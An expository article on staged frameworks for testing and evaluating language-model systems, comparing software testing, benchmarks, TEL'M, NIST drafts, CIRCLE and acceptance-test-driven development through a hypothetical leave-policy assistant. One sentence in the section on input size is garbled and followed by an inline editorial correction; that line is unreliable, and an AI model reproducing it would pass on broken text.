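# Staged frameworks for testing and evaluating language-model systems

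## What testing and evaluating a language-model system involves

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Organisations usually build a system around the model, with standing instructions, documents to consult, tools to call, and filters on inputs and outputs. Testing and evaluating the system means gathering evidence about how well it does its job, preferably before anyone depends on it. Since 2024, several research groups and standards bodies have proposed doing this in a fixed order of stages, from stating what the system is for to reporting the results. These frameworks combine two older practices, software testing and the benchmarking of machine-learning models, neither of which suits language models well.

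Suppose a company installs a policy assistant that answers employees' questions about leave and benefits from a set of approved documents. The company wants to know whether the assistant is ready for employees to use.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

US agencies use the abbreviation TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how these activities relate in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard. Evaluation is the broadest of the four and covers any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a strict method of evaluation in which the tester measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. For example, counting how many questions from a fixed list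 the policy assistant answers correctly is a test, while interviewing employees about whether they trust its answers is a form of evaluation but not a test.

Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verifying a system means checking whether it meets its specification, while validating it means checking whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST points out that validation requires the evaluator to know the use, the setting and the people involved.

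A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification for the policy assistant requires it to cite an approved passage in every answer, never contradict that passage, and reply within five seconds. A tester asks it 500 questions and every answer complies, so the assistant passes verification. But the approved documents cover only salaried staff, while most of the questions will come from warehouse workers, whose leave follows a separate union agreement. A warehouse worker who asks about sick leave gets a quick, properly cited answer that is wrong for her. The assistant therefore fails validation, and checking another 5,000 questions against the same specification would not have revealed the problem.

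Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, uses "an evaluation" to mean a set of tasks given to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark. When NIST published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it asked for comments on how to define all four terms.

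### Software testing

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of international standards on software testing. Its part on test processes (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) defines a test as an activity in which someone runs a system or component under specified conditions, observes or records the results, and evaluates some aspect of it. The basic unit of testing is the test case, which consists of preconditions, inputs and expected results. If the company had an ordinary leave calculator, the precondition in one test case might be an employee with twenty days of entitlement and six days taken, the input a request for the balance, and the expected result 14. The calculator would fail the test if it returned any other number.

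Testers first plan the work by setting the objectives, the risks to prioritize and the criteria for completing testing. They then design test cases from the available information about how the software should behave, build the test environment and data, run the cases, and report anything unexpected as an incident for someone to deal with. Finally, they write a completion report.

Testers usually work at several levels. In unit testing, they test one component alone, such as the function that counts working days between two dates. In integration testing, they check that components work together, such as that function and the personnel database. System testing covers the whole product, and acceptance testing checks whether the people who will use it find it acceptable. Testing in this order makes faults easier to trace. A wrong leave balance in the finished product could come from anywhere,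 but if the date function has already passed its unit tests, the programmer can start looking elsewhere.

Even for ordinary software, testing every input is impossible in nearly all non-trivial situations (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). Testers instead sample inputs, and one of their main methods is to divide them into equivalence partitions, classes of inputs that the software should treat alike. For example, if a calculator increases an entitlement after 12 months of service and again after 60, a tester tries 11, 12, 59 and 60 months and assumes that the values in between are handled correctly. This assumption is usually justified because the program has a branch at each threshold and none between them.

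### Benchmarks, items and trials

A machine-learning model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so its builders hold some data back and measure performance on that. When many groups use the same held-back data, they can compare results, and the data becomes a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or capability and that a community of researchers shares as a way of comparing models. A dataset typically pairs each input with a desired output, and the metric reduces the model's performance to a number. The models with the best numbers count as "state of the art".

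In software testing, somebody has to explain each failed case, whereas a failed benchmark question takes a fraction of a point off the score and usually gets no further attention. A model can top a benchmark ranking with a score of 88%, but nobody would install a leave calculator that got 12% of its test cases wrong.

Benchmarks also depend on keeping the test data out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee once the questions are public, because developers gather training text from the open internet. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have been trained on, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

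An item is one question or task in a test, and a trial is one attempt at it. Two hundred questions about leave, each put to the assistant five times, make 200 items and 1,000 trials. (Software testers use "test item" to mean the product they are testing.) An average over all trials can hide how errors are spread across items. The assistant scores 80% if it gets 160 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, but also if it gets every question right four times out of five. In the first case, the company can look for what the 40 questions have in common and fix it, while in the second, the assistant may get any question wrong.

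Real benchmarks show the same pattern. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, analyses the results of 22 models and includes two tasks on which a set of them averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each question more consistently from trial to trial on the table problems than on the logic problems, and more of the variation in the table results lay between questions.

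### Where language models strain both traditions

Every test needs a test oracle, which Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes as whatever tells you that a test passed or failed. For the leave calculator, the oracle is the number 14. For a benchmark, it is the answer key. The policy assistant answers in sentences, and many different sentences would be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued". Its example is a query with several equally acceptable answers, where what is acceptable may also depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead is asking. The oracle must accept legitimate variation and still reject an answer that gives the wrong number of days. It can be a program, a person or another language model, and each makes mistakes of its own.

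A model can also give different answers to the same question. It picks each fragment of text partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the chance, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists reasons outputs may still vary slightly, including hardware arithmetic and how providers batch requests. This variation complicates pass/fail testing. Suppose the assistant answers each of ten questions correctly in 90% of trials, independently. The chance that it passes all ten in a single run is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A rule that every test must pass would then reject the assistant in about two runs out of three, even though it hadn't changed.

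The system's intended behavior is also hard to specify. A company can write down the leave rules, but it will struggle to specify everything it means by a helpful answer, or where explaining a policy becomes giving legal advice. NIST accepts that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria. Ordinary software can lack a full written specification too. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow testers to work from an undocumented understanding of what the software should do, and many have to. But a programmer must decide what a calculator does in each case in order to write it, while the builder of a policy assistant can release it without deciding how it should respond in each case.

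Input size, the difficulty that people tend to mention first, seems to me-free reasoning to need more care.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph it was meant to open follows.]

Software testers can't try every possible input, so they group inputs that the program should treat alike, called equivalence partitions, and test a few from each. This method is less reliable for language models. An assistant may answer "How much parental leave do I get?" correctly and "my wife's due in May, what am I owed?" incorrectly, even though a personnel department would treat them as the same question. Earlier turns of the conversation can also change the answer, which is why *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) calls for analysing sequences of behaviour as well as single calls. Testers can still group questions by topic, but they have to measure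 whether the system treats the questions in a group alike.

Finally, the system under test may change, because many companies rent a model that runs on a provider's computers, and the provider can alter it without telling them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of changed configurations, software bugs and quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. This will catch a badly degraded model, but probably not a small change in how the assistant words its answers about sick leave.

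### The model and the system

Benchmarks usually score a model alone, but the company is about to install a system built around one. Suppose the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right passage, and the assistant's search component finds that passage for 80% of questions. Then only about 76% of questions get a correct answer from the right passage, which a score for the model alone would not show. NIST similarly warns that an organisation that examines only the model learns nothing about security weaknesses in the infrastructure around it. Testing therefore has to cover a stated version of the whole system, with its model, prompts, documents, tools, filters and settings.

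Software testers would normally test the parts of such a system separately. NIST expects unit and integration testing to be difficult to apply to many AI systems, or to need adapting, because models behave unpredictably and their effect on other components is hard to reason about. The model itself is hard to test this way because it has no equivalent of a unit such as the function that counts working days. The rest of the system is much easier. A tester can check in the ordinary way that the search component returns this year's sick-leave policy and that the links in citations work. The Australian government's guidance in *Evaluate* keeps the unit, integration and system levels for AI, and uses the term "formal testing" only for the phase in which a team tests a fixed version to decide whether to deploy it.

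### What drug trials and defence testing add

Neither tradition offers much guidance on drawing sound conclusions from variable results, so the proposals draw on other fields. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, contrast the "largely ad hoc" evaluation of language models with practice in healthcare, radar and defence, and also mention aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They list faults they have found in published evaluations, such as too few samples, no error bounds and test data that differ from the data in actual use. They decline to name the papers, so a reader cannot judge from their list how common each fault is.

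Language-model evaluators can usefully borrow the practice of fixing the question, the sample and the analysis in advance. Investigators in a confirmatory drug trial write down which outcome they will compare, how many patients they will enrol and which statistical method they will apply before they see the results. A team testing a radar for a defence ministry can likewise start from a required detection rate at a given range and work out how many runs it needs. Benchmark users, by contrast, often use whatever questions are available and decide what to report after seeing the scores.

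Testing many versions of a system increases the chance that one will look better by luck. Suppose a company tries twenty new sets of instructions for its assistant, none of them truly better than the old one, and accepts any improvement so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cybenko and colleagues warn evaluators against p-hacking, the practice of searching through analyses until one succeeds. The usual defence is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their objectives and approach before collecting data.

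Cybenko and colleagues concede that following their steps in strict sequence will often be "aspirational", since problems turn up once the experiments begin. They still ask evaluators to document the design and to report every later departure from it alongside the results.

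## The proposed frameworks and their stages

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and public bodies published at least six frameworks for testing language-model systems in stages. Most follow a similar sequence, in which testers state a purpose, choose what to measure, prepare the test, run it and report the results. They differ more in their starting points. TEL'M, NIST AI 800-2 and the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science begin with a measurement question, such as how often a system answers correctly. The TEVV-Athlon framework and CIRCLE begin with what an organisation or the people affected by the system want to know about it. Acceptance-test-driven development begins with requirements that the system must meet. The starting point matters because it influences which faults testers look for, and they rarely find others.

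### Starting from a measurement question

TEL'M stands for Test and Evaluation of Language Models. Cybenko and colleagues developed it at Dartmouth College, with part of the funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. They had high-value commercial, government and national security uses in mind. The framework has five steps, which they call ingredients:

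1. Identify the tasks of interest, meaning the problems that the model should solve.
2. Identify the properties of interest, such as accuracy or sensitivity to small changes in a prompt.
3. Choose a metric for each property.
4. Design the experiments that will estimate the metrics, including the statistical analysis.
5. Run the experiments and analyse the results.

Each step supplies what the next one needs. For the policy assistant, the task might be to answer employees' leave questions from the approved documents. The property might be accuracy, and the metric might be the percentage of answers that give the right entitlement. The tester then needs a sample of questions with known answers. If the company cared about consistency instead, the metric would compare several answers to the same question, so the experiment would need repeated trials.

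Experimental design comes fourth on the list, but Cybenko and colleagues advise testers to think about it from the start. One reason is that measurement can take a lot of staff time. If a personnel officer needs ten minutes to check an answer, 600 answers take 100 hours, and the company may prefer a property it can measure faster. They add that, ideally, the users, the model's provider and the testers would negotiate the plan together.

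They argue for the framework partly by listing eight faults they found in published evaluations, with remedies for each. Three of the faults lie in the test data. Evaluators may test a model on a kind of task it wasn't trained for, on the right kind of task but with an unrepresentative mix of inputs, or on public benchmark questions it may have seen in training. Two are statistical, namely too few samples and no error bounds. The other three are metrics that mean little to the system's users, answer keys of unknown quality, and reports that lack the details another group would need to repeat the work. Most of the remedies are obvious, such as using more samples or estimating the answer key's accuracy.

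If the mix of inputs is unrepresentative, TEL'M recommends matching the test data to either the expected use or the training data, and these can give very different results. A model's developers may want to know how well it learned its training material, but the company needs to know how the policy assistant will handle employees' questions. The company probably rents the model and can't see the training data. TEL'M dates from April 2024 and assumes that most users care about models trained in a specific domain. A company that gives a general-purpose model instructions and documents should read the paper's warnings about training data as warnings about the gap between the test and the actual use.

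NIST AI 800-2 gives more guidance on day-to-day practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models in partnership with US developers, released it as a draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. It covers only automated benchmark evaluations, in which no person judges the individual answers. NIST acknowledges that these evaluations cannot meet every objective but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

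The draft has nine practices in three stages:

- **Objectives and benchmarks.** Define the objectives (Practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that meet them (1.2).
- **Implementation.** Design the protocol (2.1), write the evaluation code (2.2), run the evaluation and track the results (2.3), and debug it (2.4).
- **Analysis and reporting.** Analyse the results statistically (3.1), share the details and data (3.2), and report suitably qualified claims (3.3).

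An evaluator who follows these practices ends up with a written objective, a chosen benchmark, scored answers with logs, and a report that includes the limits of its claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices almost one by one. Under Practice 2.1, evaluators weigh comparability between models, closeness to real use, cost, and getting the best performance from each model. These aims can conflict. Giving two models the same prompt treats them alike but may favour the one it suits better, while tuning a prompt for each takes longer and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

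The Princeton researchers like the structure but think the draft neglects reliability. For example, it presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they would require several trials of every item so that an evaluator can tell consistent failures from random ones. They tested 14 models from three companies and found that between early 2024 and late 2025 accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Running each item five times, as they did, makes an evaluation roughly five times as expensive. The expense seems justified for a system that a company is about to release, but perhaps not for a first comparison of ten candidate models.

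Other critics worried about who a system's errors might harm. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, joined 17 other civil society groups in asking NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements and to encourage benchmarks for particular domains, such as housing and lending.

The International Network's guide of July 2026 builds on AI 800-2. At a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members had reached what NIST (2026) calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models. Under the guide, evaluators first define their objectives, select existing evaluations, design the protocol, and experiment with prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities. Then they write the code, run the evaluation and debug it.

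The Network's guide does not cover building new tests or interpreting results, so it stops roughly where analysis and reporting begin in AI 800-2. It does advise evaluators to report uncertainty, but in the section on debugging. An outside evaluator can learn from the guide how to obtain a score, but not how to explain to a client what the score means.

The guide usefully warns that evaluators who score answers automatically may come to measure whatever a machine can score. A program can easily check whether the policy assistant gave the right number of days, but it will have more trouble determining whether an anxious employee understood the answer. The Network therefore advises evaluators to decide whether to automate as a separate step, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

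### Starting from people's concerns

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of a much broader framework, NIST AI 200-2 or TEVV-Athlon. It is for any organisation that wants to assess the real-world effects of an AI system, whether an older statistical model, a language model or an agent that acts on its own. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. It then decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and works out what they mean for the decision it has to make.

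NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The owner of the policy assistant might start from the concept of dependable advice, with correct entitlements and accurate citations as Blocks. An Event might be a trial with fifty employees, and a Tool a program that checks each citation against the approved documents.

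Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks argues that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. NIST itself warns about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being useful when people make it a target. A company that pays its supplier according to a benchmark score may get a higher score without getting a better assistant. But without a standard list, two companies may design different assessments of the same assistant, and a third company that is thinking of buying it may be unable to compare the results.

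Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026. Neither TEVV-Athlon nor AI 800-2 appears to have reached a final version by early December.

CIRCLE depends much more on people outside the technical team. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, offer it as a way to carry out the validation part of TEVV for decision-makers who don't build AI systems themselves. The 15 researchers come from universities, companies, non-profits and public laboratories, and presented their work through a 2026 conference whose proceedings carry the date 2027. CIRCLE has six stages, each with a document as its main output:

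1. **Contextualize.** Evaluators ask the people concerned what they expect and fear, and write a context brief.
2. **Identify.** They turn those concerns into scenarios and methods, and write an evaluation design plan.
3. **Represent.** They run trials with participants, following an evaluation execution plan.
4. **Compare.** They analyse the evidence and write a findings synthesis report.
5. **Learn.** They explain the findings to the people who must act on them, in a stakeholder insights brief.
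6. **Extend.** They keep watching the system in use, following a continuous monitoring plan.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical school chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community worry that staff and students will defer to it instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators call this construct over-reliance and choose behaviour that would indicate it, such as how often a teacher checks whether the chatbot's quizzes cover the required material. They then recruit teachers with varied experience from different schools, observe them at work, and combine the observations with chat transcripts and students' quiz results. After the trial, the school keeps monitoring the same behaviour. A benchmark would not detect this problem, because teachers could be giving up decisions they ought to make even if every quiz were accurate. Because the example is hypothetical,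 it shows how the stages fit together but not how well they work.

The stages are also less sequential than they look. Schwartz and colleagues put the scoring rubrics and final metrics in the analysis stage, after the trials have produced data. Evaluators who followed that order literally could choose their metrics after seeing the results, which preregistration is meant to prevent. A careful team would write the rubrics while designing the trial. CIRCLE allows this, since Schwartz and colleagues expect the people responsible for analysis to help with the design. They also admit that the method is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams couldn't sustain it alone.

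### Starting from a requirement

In test-driven development, programmers write a test before the code that should pass it. They watch the test fail (red), write code until it passes (green), and then tidy up the code. In acceptance-test-driven development, the tests describe behaviour the customer can see. Farago proposed a version for language models in 2024, abbreviated ATDLLMD, and Parupally later developed it for business use. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) extends their work.

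Liang, who works at Oracle, calls the cycle "red-train-green". A team writes tests that the current system fails, improves the system, and releases it once it passes. "Train" covers any improvement, including a new prompt, a better search component or further model training. The full process has seven phases. The team sets out the business goals and risks, writes acceptance contracts, builds the datasets and scoring rules, changes the system, validates it with automated tests and human reviewers, releases and monitors it, and turns each failure in use into a permanent test. An acceptance contract is a structured statement of what the system must and must not do, how the team will measure this, and who is accountable for the remaining risk.

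ATDLLMD is a way of developing systems as well as testing them. Changing the system as part of the process makes the test results harder to trust. Suppose the team writes 100 questions and the assistant answers 70 correctly. The team then keeps revising the prompt until the assistant answers 95 correctly. The new prompt may be better in general, or it may just suit those 100 questions, and the team can find out only by testing it on new questions. Liang therefore requires test sets that the team keeps out of development and replaces from time to time.

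Liang also concedes that contracts can contain incomplete requirements or reflect the wrong business incentives. ATDLLMD is still a proposal. Liang outlines a study to compare it with less structured ways of working but reports no results.

### The stages side by side

The stages, matched here by function, are most similar in the middle, where testers prepare and run the test. The software testing column follows the process in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. A dash means a framework has no stage for that function, although its text may still mention it.

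| Function | Software testing | TEL'M | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network | TEVV-Athlon | CIRCLE | ATDLLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Set objectives and priority risks | 1. Tasks | 1.1 Objectives | Define objectives | Articulate and organize | Contextualize | 1. Business and risk framing |
| Decide what to measure or require | Design test cases | 2. Properties; 3. Metrics | 1.1 Objectives; 1.2 Benchmarks | Define objectives; select evaluations | Define and construct | Identify | 2. Acceptance contracts |
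| Prepare the test | Build environment and data | 4. Experimental design | 2.1 Protocol; 2.2 Code | Design protocol; write code | Define and construct | Identify | 3. Evaluation assets |
| Change the system | — | — | — | — | — | — | 4. System change |
| Run the test | Run cases; report incidents | 5. Execution | 2.3 Run and track; 2.4 Debug | Run and track; debug | Apply and measure | Represent | 5. Validation |
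| Analyse the results | — | 5. Analysis | 3.1 Statistical analysis | — | Synthesize and interrogate | Compare | 5. Validation |
| Report the results | Completion report | — | 3.2 Sharing; 3.3 Claims | — | Synthesize and interrogate | Learn | — |
| Decide on release | — | — | — | — | — | — | 6. Release |
| Monitor the system in use | — | — | — | — | — | Extend | 6. Monitoring; 7. Failure conversion |

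TEL'M and AI 800-2 mainly add a separate analysis stage to the older software-testing process. Software testers can do without one because each test case normally just passes or fails. Someone who tests a language model on a sample of questions also has to infer from the scores how the model would do on questions outside the sample.

Only ATDLLMD has a stage for deciding whether to release a system. A company could follow TEL'M fully and learn that its assistant is right 91% of the time, but still have no rule for whether 91% is good enough. Monitoring stages are almost as rare, even though the policy assistant could start giving wrong answers if the company changed its leave rules and nobody replaced the old document.

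### Three ways to begin with the policy assistant

A tester who starts from a measurement question would ask how often the assistant answers leave questions correctly. Under AI 800-2, the next step is to select a benchmark, but a public benchmark is unlikely to cover this company's leave rules. TEL'M fits this case better because it recommends custom test data that match the end use. Suppose the tester takes 500 questions that employees recently sent to the personnel department, and the assistant answers 470 correctly, or 94%. That result is useful, but it covers only the property the tester chose to measure. The assistant might still tell one employee about another's sick leave if nobody thought to test privacy.

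With ATDLLMD, the team would begin by writing contracts. One of Liang's examples is a similar benefits assistant, which must answer only from approved documents, cite the relevant sections, refuse requests for personal data, pass ambiguous cases to a person and reply within a time limit. The privacy problem would come up early because the team has to list unacceptable outcomes first. Problems that nobody lists can still go undetected. For example, if the contracts refer to "approved documents" without saying which employees those documents cover, the assistant could satisfy every contract and still misinform the warehouse workers.

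CIRCLE would begin with conversations, in which warehouse workers would probably mention their separate union agreement and personnel officers might worry that employees will act on an answer without opening the passage it cites. To measure how often this happens, evaluators could run a supervised trial in which some answers contain a deliberate mistake, and count how many participants copy it onto a practice leave form. Schwartz and colleagues give little guidance on how many participants such a trial needs or what result should block a release.

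A TEVV-Athlon could start from the same worries only if the organisation adopted them as its own objectives. If management only wants to reduce calls to the personnel department, the assessment may show that calls fell by a third but provide no information about the union agreement.

The results are most useful in combination. Suppose employees ask 5,000 questions a month, each about a leave request they intend to make, and the assistant gets 6% of the answers wrong. If the trial shows that 70% of employees act on a wrong answer without checking, those 300 wrong answers lead to about 210 mistaken requests. The company could halve that number by raising accuracy from 94% to 97%, or by getting more employees to check the citation, so that only 35% act on a wrong answer. Displaying the cited passage next to each answer might be cheaper than improving the model, but the company would be unlikely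 to consider this if it had measured only accuracy.

### Formal standards and the scope of TEVV

The international standards bodies have so far stayed closer to software testing. ISO's technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2), published in November 2025, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI systems and choose test techniques based on each system's risks. According to ISO, it also maps the ordinary testing processes onto the verification and validation stages of an AI system's life.

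NIST's zero draft on TEVV would cover more than testing. A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST submits to a standards committee, which may change or reject it. At the end of July 2026 the TEVV draft was still an outline, although NIST had just published a full draft of its companion on documentation. If the work continues, it will go through a US committee to SC 42, the international subcommittee also responsible for the specification on testing AI.

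When NIST invited comments in 2025, Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected to the outline's scope. The company wrote that TEVV is "only one among many" approaches to evaluating AI, which also include benchmarking, safety evaluations under hostile conditions, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory testing for unexpected behaviour, and studies of systems in real use. It asked NIST to place TEVV among these approaches and explain how organisations can combine them.

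The letter links to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey that treats TEVV as a fairly narrow tradition rooted in formal software verification. Evaluators in this tradition try to guarantee a minimum or average level of performance, for instance in autonomous driving. This requires a deep understanding of the system, which they often lack for general-purpose models. The survey found that TEVV was one of the least common approaches at recent AI venues.

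In its outline, NIST calls testing "one methodology among many" for evaluation, and one of its examples starts with interviews to find out what users need, followed by benchmarking against those needs. If TEVV is understood this way, it already includes most of Hugging Face's alternatives, so much of the disagreement is about what "TEVV" means. The TEVV-Athlon draft, which came a year later, also partly answers the objection. Marks reports that NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation in the draft, including real-world tests.

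The choice of meaning still has practical consequences. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post from the US cybersecurity agency, argues that AI TEVV belongs within software TEVV, which engineers have used for more than four decades. Hugging Face asked NIST to draw a clearer line between the two, because software testers check fixed outputs against a specification and AI evaluators often can't. A company that took CISA's advice might hand the policy assistant to its existing software testers, who would know how to manage versions and report incidents but might never have run trials with employees.

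Exploratory testing is the hardest of Hugging Face's examples to fit into NIST's scheme. Evaluation in NIST's sense requires documented criteria, and testers can't write criteria for problems they haven't yet found. The staged frameworks have the same difficulty, since testers mostly decide what to measure before they run anything. Suppose a curious employee falsely tells the policy assistant that her manager has already approved ten extra days, and it adds them to her balance. The planned tests would have missed this if none of their questions contained false claims. Once someone had found the problem by chance, the company could add such questions to its next round of tests, as Liang recommends for every failure.

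## Stating the task, the system and the property

Before writing any questions, testers have to decide what the system is for, how much of the surrounding software and staff counts as part of it, and which of its properties to measure. Much of what they can learn from the test depends on these decisions, and careful statistics later won't correct a mistake in them.

### What makes a task testable

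TEL'M, by Cybenko and colleagues, sets three requirements for a task. It should be concrete enough for testers to describe it in prose, give examples of good performance and hypothesize how well the model will do. It should be consistent with how developers designed and trained the model. It should also be observable, meaning an end user can judge at least some meaningful properties of the responses.

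"Doing my job" is one of their examples of a task that isn't concrete enough. Suppose a personnel officer wants to know whether a language model could do her job. She answers questions about leave, calms angry managers and notices when a run of sick days points to a bigger problem. Two testers would pick different parts of the job, write different questions and get different scores, and she couldn't learn from either score what she could safely hand over. The job also falls short of the other requirements. A model that only produces text can't sit in on a disciplinary hearing, and nobody can judge some of her best work, such as talking someone out of resigning, until months later.

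"Answering employees' questions about leave and benefits from the approved documents" is much better. The officer can write down a question and what a good answer must contain, and developers routinely train language models to answer questions about a passage. The task is only partly observable to employees, who ask because they don't know the answer. They can open the cited passage, but they may need a personnel officer to judge whether it supports the assistant's answer.

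Consistency is the requirement that has lost the most relevance over time. Cybenko and colleagues illustrate it with a request to play Miles Davis's *Kind of Blue*, which ChatGPT couldn't fulfil in 2024 because of copyright and the limited kinds of output it could produce. Models now handle so many tasks that few written tasks are plainly inconsistent with their training. Testers can still rule out tasks that need information the system never receives. For example, an assistant without access to the personnel database can't tell employees how many days of leave they have left.

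### What the policy assistant must do

The company sets two requirements for the policy assistant:

1. It must answer at least 90% of expected questions correctly, with support from an approved document.
2. It must never reveal another employee's data.

Several of these words need definitions before testing can begin. "Expected questions" are the ones employees will ask in ordinary use, in the same proportions. A document supports an answer only if the cited passage contains the rule and the rule applies to the person asking. The company has now added the warehouse workers' union agreement to the approved documents, so an assistant that quotes the salaried policy to a warehouse worker has failed. "Data" includes anything an employee could infer from a refusal. If someone asks where Maria is and the assistant replies that it can't discuss her medical leave, it has revealed that she is on medical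 leave.

The company must also decide what counts as correct when there is no straightforward answer. It counts a clarifying question as correct when the employee has left out something essential, a behavior that Liang's contracts for a similar assistant also include. If the documents don't cover a question, the assistant should say so and refer the employee to the personnel department. No document can support such a reply, so the company tests these questions separately and applies the 90% requirement only to questions that the documents cover.

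Each requirement would be easy to meet without the other. An assistant that refused every question would never reveal anything.

### Where the system begins and ends

The system under test could be the model alone, the model with retrieval (the search step that fetches passages from the documents), or the whole workflow in which employees ask for leave and personnel officers approve it. This choice changes the inputs and outputs, and therefore what evaluators can learn from the test.

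| System under test | Input | Output | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A question and the right passage | An answer | Can the model apply a rule that is in front of it? |
| Model with retrieval | A question | An answer with a citation | Does the assistant find the right rule and apply it? |
| Whole workflow | An employee who needs leave | An approved or rejected request | Do employees get the leave they are entitled to? |

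People can add errors or remove them. Suppose the assistant answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each question leads to a leave request. The 80 wrong answers all produce mistaken requests, and 5% of the employees who get correct answers misread them, which adds 46 more. If the personnel officers catch half of these 126 mistakes, 63 get through, so the workflow has a lower error rate than the assistant. If the officers stop checking because the assistant is usually right, all 126 get through.

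For the privacy requirement, the boundary matters even more. A model that receives only a question and a policy passage can't reveal a colleague's sick leave, because it hasn't received that information. It could if the company gave it a tool that looks up records in the personnel database. But if the tool returns only the record of the employee who has logged in, the model has no other record to reveal, however someone words the request. A programmer can check that restriction with ordinary software tests, and it supports the claim that the system never reveals a colleague's sick leave far better than a long run of answers without a leak would.

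What testers can learn also depends on how much they can see. Cybenko and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With white-box access, testers have the code and the training data, and have usually trained the model themselves. They can study how it represents facts internally.
- With gray-box access, they know the model's architecture but not its original training data. They can test, for instance, whether further training has overcome a bias in the original model.
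- With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. They can compare models, or try to infer how one works, but the provider may limit the number of prompts or keep changing the model.

The policy assistant's rented model is a black box, but the company can inspect the search component, the documents and the instructions. When an answer is wrong, a tester can therefore check whether the search returned the right passage. If it did, the fault probably lies with the model. The tester can still learn quite a lot about the model from black-box experiments. For example, the tester can check whether the model uses the passage or relies on what it learned in training by changing "15 days" to "17 days" in a test copy of the document and seeing whether the answer changes too.

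### Properties as sets of functions

TEL'M defines a property formally. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A language model L is a function from X to Y, and L(x) is its response to input x. Let F be the set of all functions from X to Y, including useless ones such as a function that gives the same reply to every input. A property P corresponds to a subset Fₚ of F, which contains exactly the functions that have the property. The model has the property if L belongs to Fₚ.

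If P is "always correct", Fₚ contains only functions that give a correct response to every input in X. No realistic assistant is in that set. Cybenko and colleagues therefore relax the requirement by introducing an input distribution D, which specifies how likely each input is in the intended use. Let B(x) be 1 if the response to x is correct and 0 if it isn't. The relaxed property is

Pr[B(x) = 1] ≥ 0.95, for x drawn at random from D.

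This is also a property in the formal sense, and its set contains every function that is correct on at least 95% of inputs drawn from D. For the policy assistant, the company replaces 0.95 with 0.90 and sets B(x) to 1 only if the answer is correct and an approved document supports it.

Whether a model belongs to the set depends on D as well as on the model. Suppose employees ask only three questions, with 60% asking about annual leave, 36% about sick leave and 4% about jury duty. An assistant that gets only the jury duty question wrong is correct on 96% of inputs, so it has the 95% property. If jury duty rises to 10% of questions, the assistant is correct on only 90% and no longer has the property, although its answers haven't changed.

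D can be an explicit mathematical distribution, such as one that makes all strings of 100 binary digits equally likely, or an empirical one, such as all the prompts that ChatGPT received in 2023. The company might approximate D with last year's emails to the personnel department. The match won't be perfect, because people may ask software questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and may write to it more carelessly.

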